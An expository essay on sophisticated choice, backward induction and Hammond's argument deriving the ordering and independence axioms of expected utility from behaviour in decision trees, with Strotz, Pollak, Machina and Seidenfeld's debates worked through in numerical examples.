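# Sophisticated choice, backward induction and Hammond's dynamic consistency argument

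## How should an agent choose when it expects to change its mind?

Sophisticated choice is a method for making several decisions in a row. An agent who uses it predicts its own later choices and makes the best present choice given that prediction, even if it dislikes what it predicts. The idea comes from economics, where Robert Strotz described it in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) while studying people who make spending plans and then abandon them. Over the next two decades, Robert Pollak, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari corrected and extended the account. Decision theorists later used it to study whether rationality requires the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. One way to find out is to see how agents who violate the axioms fare in a sequence of decisions. In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond published a theorem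 that derives two of the axioms, ordering and independence, from conditions on behaviour in such sequences.

### Trees, plans and two axioms

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of decisions and chance events, with an outcome at the end of each path. Squares usually mark the decisions and circles the chance events. A plan specifies what to do at every decision point the agent might reach. To solve the tree by backward induction, we work out what the agent will choose at the last decision points, cross out the branches it will not take, then move back one step and repeat.

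Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Transitivity means that someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to cocoa must also prefer coffee to cocoa. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options or call them equally good, so a student who can do neither for careers in music and law violates it.

Independence is the condition that an agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't change when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) gives an example. Suppose you prefer £30 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of £50. Mixing each option with a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing turns them into a 25 per cent chance of £30 and a 20 per cent chance of £50. Independence requires you to prefer the 25 per cent chance of £30, but many people switch to the 20 per cent chance of £50.

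A person who switches has a problem when the choice comes in stages. Suppose you have a 25 per cent chance of reaching a point where you pick between the sure £30 and the gamble. Beforehand you plan to gamble, because you prefer an overall 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. If you get there, you take the £30. Your tastes have not changed, and only the chance event has passed. So an agent can have reason to expect to change its mind even if its tastes never change, although Strotz and his successors started with changing tastes.

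### Rewards of 4, 6 and 10

Suppose an agent can take only one of three rewards: 4 at time 0, 6 at time 1 or 10 at time 2. It values any future reward at half its size, however far off it is.

| | Reward of 4 | Reward of 6 | Reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at time 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Worth at time 1 | no longer available | 6 | 5 |

The naive agent starts on the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will carry the plan out. At time 0 that plan is to wait for the 10. At time 1 the 6 is available immediately while the 10 is still delayed, so the agent takes the 6, the option it ranked last at time 0.

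The sophisticated agent works backward. It sees that at time 1 it would take the 6, so it rules out getting the 10. At time 0 it therefore chooses between a reward of 4 now and a reward of 6 that it currently values at 3, and it takes the 4.

The agent can get the 10 by binding itself in advance, for instance by paying someone to lock the 6 away. It can also get the 10 through resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan and carrying it out even though its preferences at time 1 favour taking the 6. Philosophers dispute whether rationality ever requires resolute choice, and Hey and Lotito note the practical question of how people get themselves to do it.

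The sophisticated agent gets the smallest reward, though by the standards of time 0 it does better than the naive agent, 4 against 3. Waiting for the 10 would have been better still, both at time 0 and at time 1, when an agent who has waited has something worth 5 to look forward to and one who took the 4 has nothing left to come. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, proves a general version of this for hyperbolic discounting, where the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Some other consumption path always beats the sophisticated agent's path from the standpoint of every date. Sophistication is the best response to a lack of control over one's later choices, but the agent would do better if it had that control.

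Most people do not seem to be sophisticated choosers. Hey and Lotito had 50 students at the University of York play through twelve decision trees with money at stake, and also bid for the right to play them. Most of the students looked naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few looked sophisticated. The sample is small, and the trees involved gambles rather than delays. People who get the same question twice in such experiments also answer differently roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time, so I would not rely on the exact proportions.

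### Which plans survive

Strotz's agent has a fixed stock of goods to consume between time 0 and a final date T, and faces no uncertainty. At each moment τ it values a consumption path C by adding up the utility u of consumption at every date t, with a weight λ on each date:

Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

The weight on a date depends on t − τ, its distance from the present, so the whole schedule of weights shifts forward as time passes. Strotz contrasts this with caring about a calendar date. You may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is your birthday, and that reason is as strong in January as in August. If you instead weight the champagne by how far away it is, its weight changes as the day approaches.

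When will such an agent stick to its plan? The best plan at time 0 equalises discounted marginal utility, λ(t) times the extra utility from a little more consumption at t, across all dates. If it were higher at one date than at another, moving some consumption there would help. It follows that along the plan marginal utility has to grow at exactly the rate at which the weights shrink, which is −λ′(t)/λ(t). An agent who draws up a fresh plan at a later time τ gets the same condition with t − τ in place of t. If the old plan is still the best one, the same consumption path satisfies both conditions, and therefore

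λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) for every t and τ.

The proportional rate of discounting must then be the same at every distance, and the only functions with that property are exponential functions of the form λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. Conversely, sliding an exponential function forward multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the agent's ranking of paths doesn't change. In the example above, the weights were 1, ½ and ½. If they had been 1, ½ and ¼, the 10 would have been worth only 2.5 at time 0, less than the 6 was worth then, and the agent would not have planned to wait for it.

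The result assumes that the weight on a future date depends only on how far away that date is. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, lets the weight depend on both the date s and the date of evaluation t, and finds that the agent keeps to its plans whenever the weight has the form σ(s)/σ(t). Exponential discounting is the only case of this form in which the weight depends only on the distance s − t.

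Strotz thought that most people start life giving the near future too much weight to choose consistently over time, and he described two strategies for coping. One is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, joining the army, and his own choice to have his salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used. He thought people would precommit more if the future were certain, but because it isn't, they also value keeping their options open.

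His other strategy, consistent planning, is a form of sophisticated choice. Someone who cannot bind himself to a plan looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

### Strotz's formula and Pollak's correction

Strotz also gave a formula for the consistent plan. He imagined that the agent controls its consumption only for a very short interval and takes everything after that as given. Within the interval, only the slope of the discount function λ at the present, λ′(0), matters. As the interval shrinks to zero, he concluded, the agent behaves like an exponential discounter with discount factor k = e^λ′(0). This replaces the true discount function with the exponential curve that is tangent to it at the present.

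Pollak showed in 1968 that the formula is wrong. According to Shefrin, Pollak thought it implausible that a farsighted agent's consumption should depend only on how it discounts the next instant, and found a counterexample in logarithmic utility, u = ln c.

An example with three dates shows why logarithmic utility is useful here. An agent has 120 units to consume and gives the three dates weights of 1, ½ and ½. At time 0 the best plan is to consume 60, 30 and 30. A naive agent consumes 60, but at time 1 it wants to divide the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. A sophisticated agent knows at time 0 that its later self will consume two thirds of whatever is left. The logarithm of two thirds of the savings is the logarithm of the savings plus a constant, which doesn't affect how much to save. The sophisticated agent therefore also consumes 60 at time 0, and both agents follow the path 60, 40, 20.

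Since the two paths coincide, Pollak could compute the sophisticated path by computing the naive one. In continuous time, consumption along it grows at the rate

[λ(T − t) − 1] / ∫ₜᵀ λ(z − t) dz,

a negative number, since consumption falls. The expression contains the whole discount function out to the final date, whereas Strotz's formula gives the constant rate λ′(0). The two agree if discounting is exponential and in general they do not.

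Pollak used backward induction. He fixed a finite number of decision dates and found the best path from the last one. He then worked back to the first date, at each step choosing the best path among those that end in the way already found. For continuous time, he let the number of decision dates grow without limit and assumed that the paths converge.

Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, thinks that Strotz's approach was right but that he chose the wrong constant. Encarnacion's agent should replace its discount function at the outset with an exponential one, at a rate that gives the present its original share of the total weight, and then follow the resulting plan. I don't think this answers Pollak. Unless the agent can act at every date on weights other than its own, which is close to resoluteness, it will reach the next date, consult its actual preferences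 and depart from the plan.

### When there is no best plan

Backward induction always works when there are finitely many options and a rule for breaking ties. Peleg and Yaari found in 1973 that it can fail when there are infinitely many. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a short version of Peleg and Yaari's counterexample with four dates, in which utility equals the amount consumed and future amounts again count half.

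At date 1 the agent picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. At date 2 it can either consume 0.4 and be sure of 1 at each of dates 3 and 4, or consume 1 and leave its date-3 self to choose between γ at date 3 and 1 at date 4.

Backward induction starts at date 3, when the delayed 1 is worth 0.5, so the agent takes γ if γ is above 0.5 and waits if it is below. At date 2, consuming 1 is worth 1.5 if the date-3 self will wait and at most 1.4 if it will not, while the safe option is worth 1.4. The date-2 self therefore takes the safe option when γ is above 0.5 and consumes 1 when γ is below 0.5.

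The date-1 self wants the safe option taken because that gives more consumption in total. This requires γ above 0.5, but the date-1 self wants it as close to 0.5 as possible, since every increase in γ reduces its own consumption. Setting γ at 0.51 gives it a value of 1.69, and 0.501 gives 1.699. At exactly 0.5, the date-3 self is indifferent. If it breaks the tie by waiting, as the date-2 self would like, the date-2 self consumes 1 and the value to the date-1 self drops to 1.5. Lowering γ to 0.4 gives only 1.6. Because there is no smallest number above 0.5, the date-1 self can always find a better γ than the one it picks.

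If the date-3 self broke the tie the other way, γ = 0.5 would be best and the problem would disappear in this example. But Gul and Pesendorfer point out that any tie-breaking rule based on past consumption alone leads to a similar problem in some other example.

Peleg and Yaari remedied this by treating the successive selves as players in a game. A solution is then a Nash equilibrium, in which each self has a strategy and none gains by changing its own. These strategies can depend on which decision problems the agent faced earlier as well as on what it consumed, so a later self can break a tie differently depending on what an earlier self passed up. Steven Goldman proved in 1980 that such an equilibrium exists whenever the utility function at each date is continuous. In his proof, as Shefrin describes it, later selves break ties to punish earlier ones for leaving the expected path. Goldman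 also argued that Peleg and Yaari had used the wrong equilibrium concept in their own example, which does have a Nash equilibrium.

The dependence on history is hard to avoid. Bernheim and Ray (1986) observe in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* that consistent plans in which the past matters only through what it leaves behind, such as the remaining stock, do not generally exist. Gul and Pesendorfer complain that when history matters in other ways, behaviour can jump in response to tiny changes in the problem. This prevents the use of calculus, which is the main reason for using continuous quantities. They also prove that Strotz's model without history-dependent tie-breaking fails on some problem with four or more dates whenever preferences are continuous, more consumption is always better, and the agent would like to bind itself even over very small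 stakes.

They propose a substitute in which the agent can resist temptation, but doing so lowers its utility. If resisting lowers utility enough, the agent gives in just where Strotz's agent would, and no finite set of observed choices can distinguish the two models. They also show how to detect sophistication from behaviour by asking people in advance whether they would like some of their later options removed. A naive agent in the 4, 6, 10 case sees no point in having the 6 removed, since it expects to wait for the 10 anyway, but a sophisticated agent will pay to have it removed.

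### When foresight makes no difference

Hammond's 1976 paper "Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice" represents the same problem with decision trees. His example is a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have started, they will prefer to go on. A naive person therefore becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one never starts. This is the 4, 6, 10 case again, with abstaining as the 4, addiction as the 6 and stopping in time as the 10.

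Hammond asked whether any stable ranking of the outcomes could produce such choices. Suppose the agent is offered only two of the three rewards at a time. Between 4 and 6 it takes the 4, between 6 and 10 it takes the 6, and between 4 and 10 it waits for the 10. The naive and the sophisticated agent both choose in this same cycle, so no stable ranking can produce their choices. In the abstract on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, Hammond states the general result that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice correspond to a preference relation if and only if they coincide, which happens when tastes are "essentially consistent".

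A change of taste need not cause trouble. If we replace the 4 with a 2, the agent still changes its mind about the 10, but now even a sophisticated agent prefers going on and getting the 6 (worth 3) to stopping at 2. Both agents end up with the 6, and their choices fit a single ranking, with 6 first, 10 second and 2 last. The reversal causes trouble in the original case because the 4 lies between the other two rewards in the agent's initial ranking.

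Pollak's logarithmic case also fits. The agent revises its plan at every step, but *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that some agent with a single, unchanging utility function would choose the same path. Logarithmic utility with fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1, for instance, produces the path 60, 40, 20.

For other utility functions, foresight does change how much people save, but it doesn't always make impatient people save more. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, use the utility function c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ measures how strongly the agent resists shifting consumption between dates and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. They show that, whatever the pattern of discounting, the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as the naive one when θ is 1 or more, and no larger a fraction when θ is below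 1.

An impatient agent who knows that its later self will spend too fast has a reason to save less, because each unit saved does less good, and a reason to save more, because the last date will be left with too little. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), these two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the agent has 120 units and gives the three dates weights of 1, ½ and ½. When θ is ½, the naive agent consumes 80 units at the first date and the sophisticated agent consumes about 83. When θ is 2, they consume about 49.7 and 49.3 respectively.

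Groneck and colleagues also find that the rule fails when the agent has risky labour income or cannot borrow freely. Most households are in at least one of these situations, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that teaching people to foresee their own impatience would make them save more.

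## How does Hammond derive ordering and independence from behaviour in decision trees?

Hammond showed in 1976 that agents with changing tastes can make choices that fit no stable ranking. He then asked what follows if the shape of a decision tree is not allowed to affect the outcome. As he recalls in Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), he wanted a better argument for transitivity than the money pump, a series of attractive offers that leaves the agent with what it started with and less money. He thought this argument ignored that people will pay less for each swap as they get poorer. He found his alternative in 1974 or 1975, for trees without risk. In 1980, while travelling between two conferences, he realised that the same idea would yield independence if he added chance events. He published the full theory in 1988 as "Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility".

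### The premises

The theory is about a rule that specifies which moves are acceptable at each decision point of every tree. The rule may allow several moves at a point, but it must allow at least one. Hammond puts three conditions on the rule.

One assumption is an unrestricted domain, which means the rule has to cover every logically possible finite tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defends this by arguing that a theory limited to some trees will be unable to handle problems that might arise. The proofs also depend on this assumption, because they involve constructing whatever tree is needed.

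Another condition is subtree consistency, which means that the agent behaves at a decision point as it would if the rest of the tree were a fresh problem, regardless of how it got there or what it planned on the way.

The last condition is consequentialism in Hammond's sense, the requirement that acceptable outcomes depend only on which outcomes are attainable. If two differently shaped trees make the same outcomes attainable, acceptable behaviour must therefore lead to the same outcomes in both. We can then write C(F) for the acceptable outcomes from a menu F, whatever the tree.

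An outcome is attainable if some plan leads to it. To find a tree's menu, the set of its attainable outcomes, we start at the end and work back. At a decision point we pool the outcomes of all the branches. At a chance event we take one outcome from each branch and combine them into a lottery, using the branches' probabilities. We find the acceptable outcomes in the same way, except that at each decision point we pool only the outcomes of the branches that the rule allows.

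### The proof of ordering

Suppose someone takes coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee. If we offer all three drinks at once, at least one must be acceptable, say coffee. Now we offer the drinks in two steps: the person can take tea immediately, or go on and choose later between coffee and cocoa. The same three drinks are attainable, so by consequentialism coffee must still be an acceptable result. But by subtree consistency the later decision is like a fresh choice between coffee and cocoa, where the person takes only cocoa, so the premises contradict each other. The same contradiction follows if we start with tea or cocoa, because for each drink there is another that beats it, and we can leave that pair to the later decision.

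Hammond's general proof in *Rationality in Economics* uses the same kind of tree. For any menu F that contains a and b, the agent can either take one of the other options in F immediately or go on to choose between a and b.

Suppose a is acceptable from F. By consequentialism, a is an acceptable result of the two-step tree, so it must be acceptable to go on and then to choose a. By subtree consistency, a is also acceptable from the pair {a, b}. If b is also acceptable from that pair, the agent may go on and choose b, so b is an acceptable result of the tree and therefore acceptable from F.

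Call a "at least as good as" b if a is acceptable from the pair {a, b}. This relation is complete because the rule always allows at least one option. To show that it is transitive, suppose that a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, and consider the menu of all three. If c is acceptable from this menu, then so is b, because b is acceptable from the pair {b, c}. If b is acceptable, then so is a, because a is acceptable from the pair {a, b}. Since at least one of the three is acceptable, a must be. It must then also be acceptable from the pair {a, c}, so a is at least as good as c.

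The converse also holds. In trees without risk, any ordering generates behaviour that satisfies the premises. As Hammond points out, this includes very unreasonable orderings, so rationality must require more than the premises.

### The proof of independence

With chance events, the outcomes become lotteries. In the earlier example, L is a sure £30, M is an 80 per cent chance of £50, and N is nothing. The first tree starts with a chance event that leads to a choice between L and M with probability 25 per cent, and otherwise the agent gets N. The second tree has a single decision, between a 25 per cent chance of £30 and a 20 per cent chance of £50.

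The same two lotteries are attainable in both trees, because planning to take L or M in the first gives the same overall odds as choosing the corresponding lottery in the second. Consequentialism therefore requires the same lotteries to be acceptable in both. Subtree consistency requires the decision in the first tree to be the same as a fresh choice between L and M. So someone who takes the sure £30 in a fresh choice gets a 25 per cent chance of £30 in the first tree, and must choose that lottery in the second.

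None of this depends on the particular lotteries. For any L, M and N and any probability α greater than 0 and less than 1,

L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N,

which is the independence axiom.

The probability α can't be zero. If it were, both mixtures would be N, and since N is at least as good as itself, the equivalence would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries. Hammond therefore prunes branches with zero probability from his trees. He thinks this is harmless for a single decision-maker but not in game theory, where an equilibrium depends on how players would respond to moves that nobody is going to make. To cover games, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* uses infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number. The two proofs carry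 over almost unchanged.

Ordering and independence are not quite enough for expected utility. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries over gold, silver and nothing by the chance of gold, and uses the chance of silver only to break ties. It prefers a 50.1 per cent chance of gold, with nothing otherwise, to a 50 per cent chance of gold with silver otherwise. It would still prefer the first lottery if the extra chance of gold were only a millionth of a per cent, but if the chances of gold were equal, it would prefer the second. The agent's preferences satisfy both axioms, but no utility function represents them.

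Hammond excludes such jumps with a continuity condition. If a move stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach some positive limit, it must be acceptable at the limit too. The agent then has to maximise expected utility, Σ p(y)·v(y), where p(y) is the probability of outcome y and v(y) its utility. Only the zero point and the unit of v are arbitrary.

### Which premise does each agent give up?

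The many people who prefer L to M but switch to the 20 per cent chance of £50 violate at least one of Hammond's premises. Which one depends on what they choose when the decision comes after the chance event.

| Agent | Fresh choice: £30 or an 80% chance of £50 | Single choice: a 25% chance of £30 or a 20% chance of £50 | Choice after the chance event | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | £30 | Chance of £50 | £30 | Consequentialism |
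| Sophisticated | £30 | Chance of £50 | £30 | Consequentialism |
| Resolute | £30 | Chance of £50 | Chance of £50 | Subtree consistency |

The sophisticated agent treats the decision after the chance event as a fresh problem, so it satisfies subtree consistency. Both lotteries are attainable in both trees, but it gets a 25 per cent chance of £30 from one tree and a 20 per cent chance of £50 from the other. The naive agent does the same here, because there is no earlier decision at which foresight could help. The resolute agent gets the same lottery from both trees, but only by gambling at a point where it would take the £30 in a fresh problem.

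People usually call Hammond's reasoning a dynamic consistency argument, and he himself uses "dynamic consistency" for what is here called subtree consistency. The name is misleading. Even the naive drug-taker, who plans to stop and then carries on, satisfies that condition, because it concerns what people do and not whether they keep to their plans. In the interview with Mongin, Hammond calls it almost tautological, since an earlier plan has no force by the time the agent reaches the decision. Consequentialism, he says, "does by far the most work". (Many later authors use "consequentialism" for ignoring the past at each decision point, which is close to subtree consistency, so the same word can stand for different premises in different papers.)

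A sophisticated agent can resist the argument by disputing what counts as attainable. Hammond counts a lottery as attainable if some plan leads to it, even if the agent would never carry out the plan. The sophisticated agent knows it would take the £30 after the chance event, so it can reply that the 20 per cent chance of £50 was never available to it.

Hammond's defence draws on John von Neumann's view that players of a game lose nothing by choosing a complete plan at the start instead of moving step by step. Ned McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) also reads Hammond's principle as requiring the two ways of choosing to agree. But Hammond told Mongin that step-by-step choice can't be reduced to choosing a plan when a person's preferences are dynamically inconsistent. He regards the sophisticated person who avoids the drug as rational only in a sense, because they have recognised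 that they are in a game against a later self with different tastes. That makes it hard to use von Neumann's principle against someone who violates independence, since that person can accept that they face the same kind of game, and the dispute is about whether a rational person could be in that position.

### Machina's objection

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, attacks subtree consistency instead. An agent who reaches the choice between L and M has already run a 75 per cent risk of getting nothing. Subtree consistency requires the agent to ignore that risk because it is over. Machina replies that ignoring it makes sense only if preferences between L and M don't depend on what they are mixed with. That condition is independence, so someone who rejects independence has no reason to accept subtree consistency.

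Machina's agent instead evaluates each remaining option together with the risks it has already borne. After the chance event it still compares a 20 per cent chance of £50 with a 25 per cent chance of £30, so it gambles, as planned. It behaves like the resolute agent, but without acting against its preferences at the time, because those preferences take the past risk into account.

He illustrates this with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. The coin favours Abigail, but Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. Most of us would side with the mother when she tells him that he has had his chance.

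Hammond replies to Mongin by asking why, if the rest of a tree can differ from a fresh problem when there is risk, it can't also differ when there is none. If it can, Machina and McClennen lose Hammond's argument for ordering, although both assume that preferences form an ordering. But Machina can answer that a risk the agent has run is different from an option it has turned down, and that only the risk matters. He can also support ordering in some other way.

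Hammond's other reply is stronger. If past risks matter, an agent can't solve any tree without knowing what came before it. To decide between £30 and the gamble, the agent would need to know about the 75 per cent risk and every other risk they have run, unless they had a principle for deciding which ones are relevant. Hammond thinks Machina and McClennen need to give a fuller theory of how past risks and resolutions count.

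### What counts as a consequence?

Hammond can also accept the mother's behaviour without giving up any premise. If fairness matters, Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail simply getting it. Once the coin has landed, a second toss no longer offers anything the mother wants. Hammond treats equity in general this way, and he credits Machina and the philosopher John Broome with discussing essentially the same idea. He treats resolute choice similarly: if it matters whether people keep their resolutions, the description of the outcome should include whether they kept them.

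But almost any behaviour can now pass the test. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives the example of a person whose preferences depend on whether Barbara would have started shouting in a situation that never arose. This person is a consequentialist only if outcomes include what Barbara would have done as well as what people actually do. Similarly, someone who violates independence can say that getting nothing after turning down a sure £30 is worse than getting nothing when they were unlikely to win anyway. If these are different outcomes, the two trees in the proof no longer offer the same menu, and Hammond's premises don't require the same choice in both.

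Hammond admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we put no limits on what an outcome can include. It has content only once we fix a set of outcomes, and he would rather people argued about what belongs in that set. That is reasonable, but it means the theorem alone can't show that people with the common preferences about £30 and £50 are irrational. We would also have to show that the feature they care about should not count as part of an outcome.

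A broad notion of outcomes also fits badly with the unrestricted domain. The proofs let us attach any outcome to the end of any tree, but "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be the outcome of a tree in which nobody tosses anything. Hammond allows entirely hypothetical trees, but such a tree seems self-contradictory.

### Regret and completeness

Hammond returned to the theory in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). He now starts by dividing the outcomes in each menu into those that are regrettable and those that are not, with at least one that is not. Regret here means a mistake that the agent could have recognised in advance, rather than bad luck or a feeling of disappointment. His example, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems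 trifling. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

Hammond calls preferences between pairs of outcomes "prerational" if some rule of behaviour avoids regrettable outcomes at every point of every finite tree. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they satisfy ordering, independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities.

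In this version, subtree consistency follows from how Hammond defines behaviour, so it is no longer a separate premise. Hammond allows the agent to make a new plan at every point and defines its behaviour as the first move of its current plan. This definition excludes the resolute agent, unless its resolutions count as part of the outcomes.

The language of regret does show why violating independence is uncomfortable. An agent with the common preferences who reaches the choice between £30 and the gamble will make a regrettable choice either way. Taking the £30 is a mistake by the standards it had before the chance event, and gambling is a mistake by the standards it would apply to a fresh choice. Still, a resolute agent can say that only the earlier standards count, and a sophisticated agent can say that only the later ones do.

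The new version also shows more clearly where completeness comes from. Hammond defines one outcome as at least as good as another if it is not regrettable when the two are the only options. Since at least one of the two must be free of regret, every pair is comparable by definition. He defends this with a remark by the economist Kenneth Arrow, "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", and adds that where abstaining is possible, we can list it as one of the options.

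But people sometimes have to choose between options they can't rank. A student who can't compare careers in music and law still has to choose, and may find either acceptable. Hammond's definition then classifies the two careers as equally good.

In August 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni commented on Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), in which the AI model Claude summarises Hammond's paper. Hammond praised the summary. DiGiovanni asked whether the theorem shows only that we can describe an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete. He wanted to know whether people should have complete preferences when they compare their options in the first place. Grilo agreed that the result is only about behaviour, and quoted Claude's explanation that the theorem can't distinguish "equally good" from "not comparable".

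That is true of a single pair of options, but the difference can show with three. Suppose the student would also accept either law or a music career with a slightly higher salary, but would always choose the higher-paid music career over the lower-paid one. If "acceptable" meant "equally good", both music careers would be as good as law and therefore as good as each other, which they are not. So the student's choices violate transitivity, and the theorem does rule them out.

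The student's behaviour could satisfy all of Hammond's premises without the student finding a complete ranking by deliberation. They could adopt one arbitrarily and act on it in every tree, even if they still believed that music and law can't be compared.

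## Is giving up ordering safer than giving up independence?

Hammond's premises imply both ordering and independence, but many decision theorists want to give up one of these axioms because they think reasonable people violate expected utility theory. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) that they should give up ordering. In his view, people who violate independence become incoherent when they make decisions in sequence, while people without a complete ranking of their options need not.

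### Paying $10 to lose an option

Suppose an agent violates independence in the same way as before, but with larger sums. It prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. It can either take a 20 per cent chance of $3,990 now or enter a tree. The tree gives it a 25 per cent chance of choosing between $3,000 for sure and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and otherwise nothing. The same random draws settle both options, so the agent wins the $3,990 in exactly the cases where gambling inside the tree would have won it $4,000.

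A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the $3,000 if it reached that choice inside the tree. Entering therefore gives it a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and it prefers the 20 per cent chance of $3,990, so it stays out. If it had entered and gambled, it would have had $10 more whenever it won and the same amount whenever it lost. The agent gives up the $10 only to prevent itself from taking the $3,000.

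*Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (Rabinowicz 1995) describes a tree of the same form in which the agent pays a small cost whether it wins or loses, so it ends up worse off in every case. Rabinowicz adds that such agents sometimes avoid free information. The agent in our example would rather commit to the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 before learning whether it is in the lucky 25 per cent, because if it learned that it was, it would take the $3,000.

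The sophisticated agent can again reply that the better plan was never available to it, so it has nothing to regret. Rabinowicz thinks the agent can accept the result for this reason. But Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, treats avoiding plans that do worse in every case as an undisputed requirement of rationality.

Jaffray proposes a compromise between the agent's present and future selves. The agent lists the plans that no other plan dominates, works backward, and strikes out any that would require too large a sacrifice at a later decision point. It then follows the best plan left. Suppose the gamble is worth $2,800 to our agent in a fresh choice. Carrying out the plan to gamble then means giving up $200 of value by turning down the $3,000. An agent willing to do that gets its 20 per cent chance of $4,000. An unwilling agent enters the tree and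 takes the $3,000, because the $3,990 lottery was never on the list. The unwilling agent initially ranks this plan below what the sophisticated agent gets, so refusing dominated plans doesn't help an agent without resolve.

Some philosophers object to backward induction because it requires an agent to expect to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally. Rabinowicz points out that this problem doesn't arise in trees as short as these. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid the problem in their argument against preferring or shunning bets with unknown odds, another common way of violating independence. They argue that under general conditions, people with either attitude will give something up for no gain when they could have kept it without any sacrifice.

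### Seidenfeld's substitution principle

Seidenfeld's own argument does not depend on the lost $10. He assumes that the agent has stable preferences and uses backward induction, so the agent counts a plan as feasible only if it expects to follow through. A plan is admissible if no feasible plan is better. He adds a principle, which Rabinowicz calls dynamic substitution, that replacing an option at a later decision point with an equally good one should not change whether a plan is admissible.

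A variant of Seidenfeld's example that Rabinowicz constructed shows how violating independence leads to violating this principle. With the amounts used above, the agent chooses between two branches:

- The free branch gives a 25 per cent chance of choosing between $3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000.
- The $10 branch costs $10 whatever happens, and gives a 25 per cent chance of choosing between the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and nothing.

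On the free branch, the agent would take the $3,000. On the $10 branch, it would gamble, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall. Even after the fee, it prefers that to the free branch's 25 per cent chance of $3,000, so it pays the $10.

If the gamble on the $10 branch is replaced with $2,800, which the agent considers equally good, the branch offers a 25 per cent chance of $2,800 for a $10 fee. That is plainly worse than a free 25 per cent chance of $3,000, so the agent switches branches. Replacing an option with one the agent values equally has made an admissible plan inadmissible. Seidenfeld blames this on the violation of independence, not on backward induction.

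Another awkward feature of the original version of the example is that the agent will regret paying the $10 whichever way the chance event goes. If it is unlucky, it has lost $10 for nothing. If it is lucky, it would rather be choosing between the $3,000 and the gamble without having paid. But as Ned McClennen pointed out, the regret may not last. The agent may go on to win the $4,000, whereas it would have taken the $3,000 if it hadn't paid.

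### Does substitution beg the question?

*Economics and Philosophy* printed replies by McClennen and Hammond with Seidenfeld's article. The journal's *Editors' Note* describes McClennen as supporting giving up independence and Hammond as opposing any weakening of expected utility theory.

McClennen objected that people who reject independence have no reason to accept dynamic substitution. They already deny that swapping equally good prizes inside a lottery leaves its value unchanged. Our agent, for example, values the gamble at $2,800 but prefers a 25 per cent chance of the gamble to a 25 per cent chance of $2,800. If a swap can matter when the prize follows a chance event, it could also matter when a decision comes in between.

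In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld tried to derive the principle from premises that a sophisticated agent should accept. He considered two plans that are identical except that at one later point the agent takes the gamble in one and the $2,800 in the other. The agent can choose either plan or an option worse than both. At the later point, both the gamble and the money are admissible, so Seidenfeld concluded that both plans must be admissible at the start. If the agent's choices come from a single ordering, two options that are admissible from the same menu are equally good and can therefore replace each other in every other menu, which gives dynamic substitution.

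Rabinowicz argues in the Swedish article, and again in *On Seidenfeld's Criticism of Sophisticated Violations of the Independence Axiom* (1997), that the proof fails. He objects to the step from "both options are admissible later" to "both plans are admissible now", because whether it holds depends on how the agent expects to break the tie.

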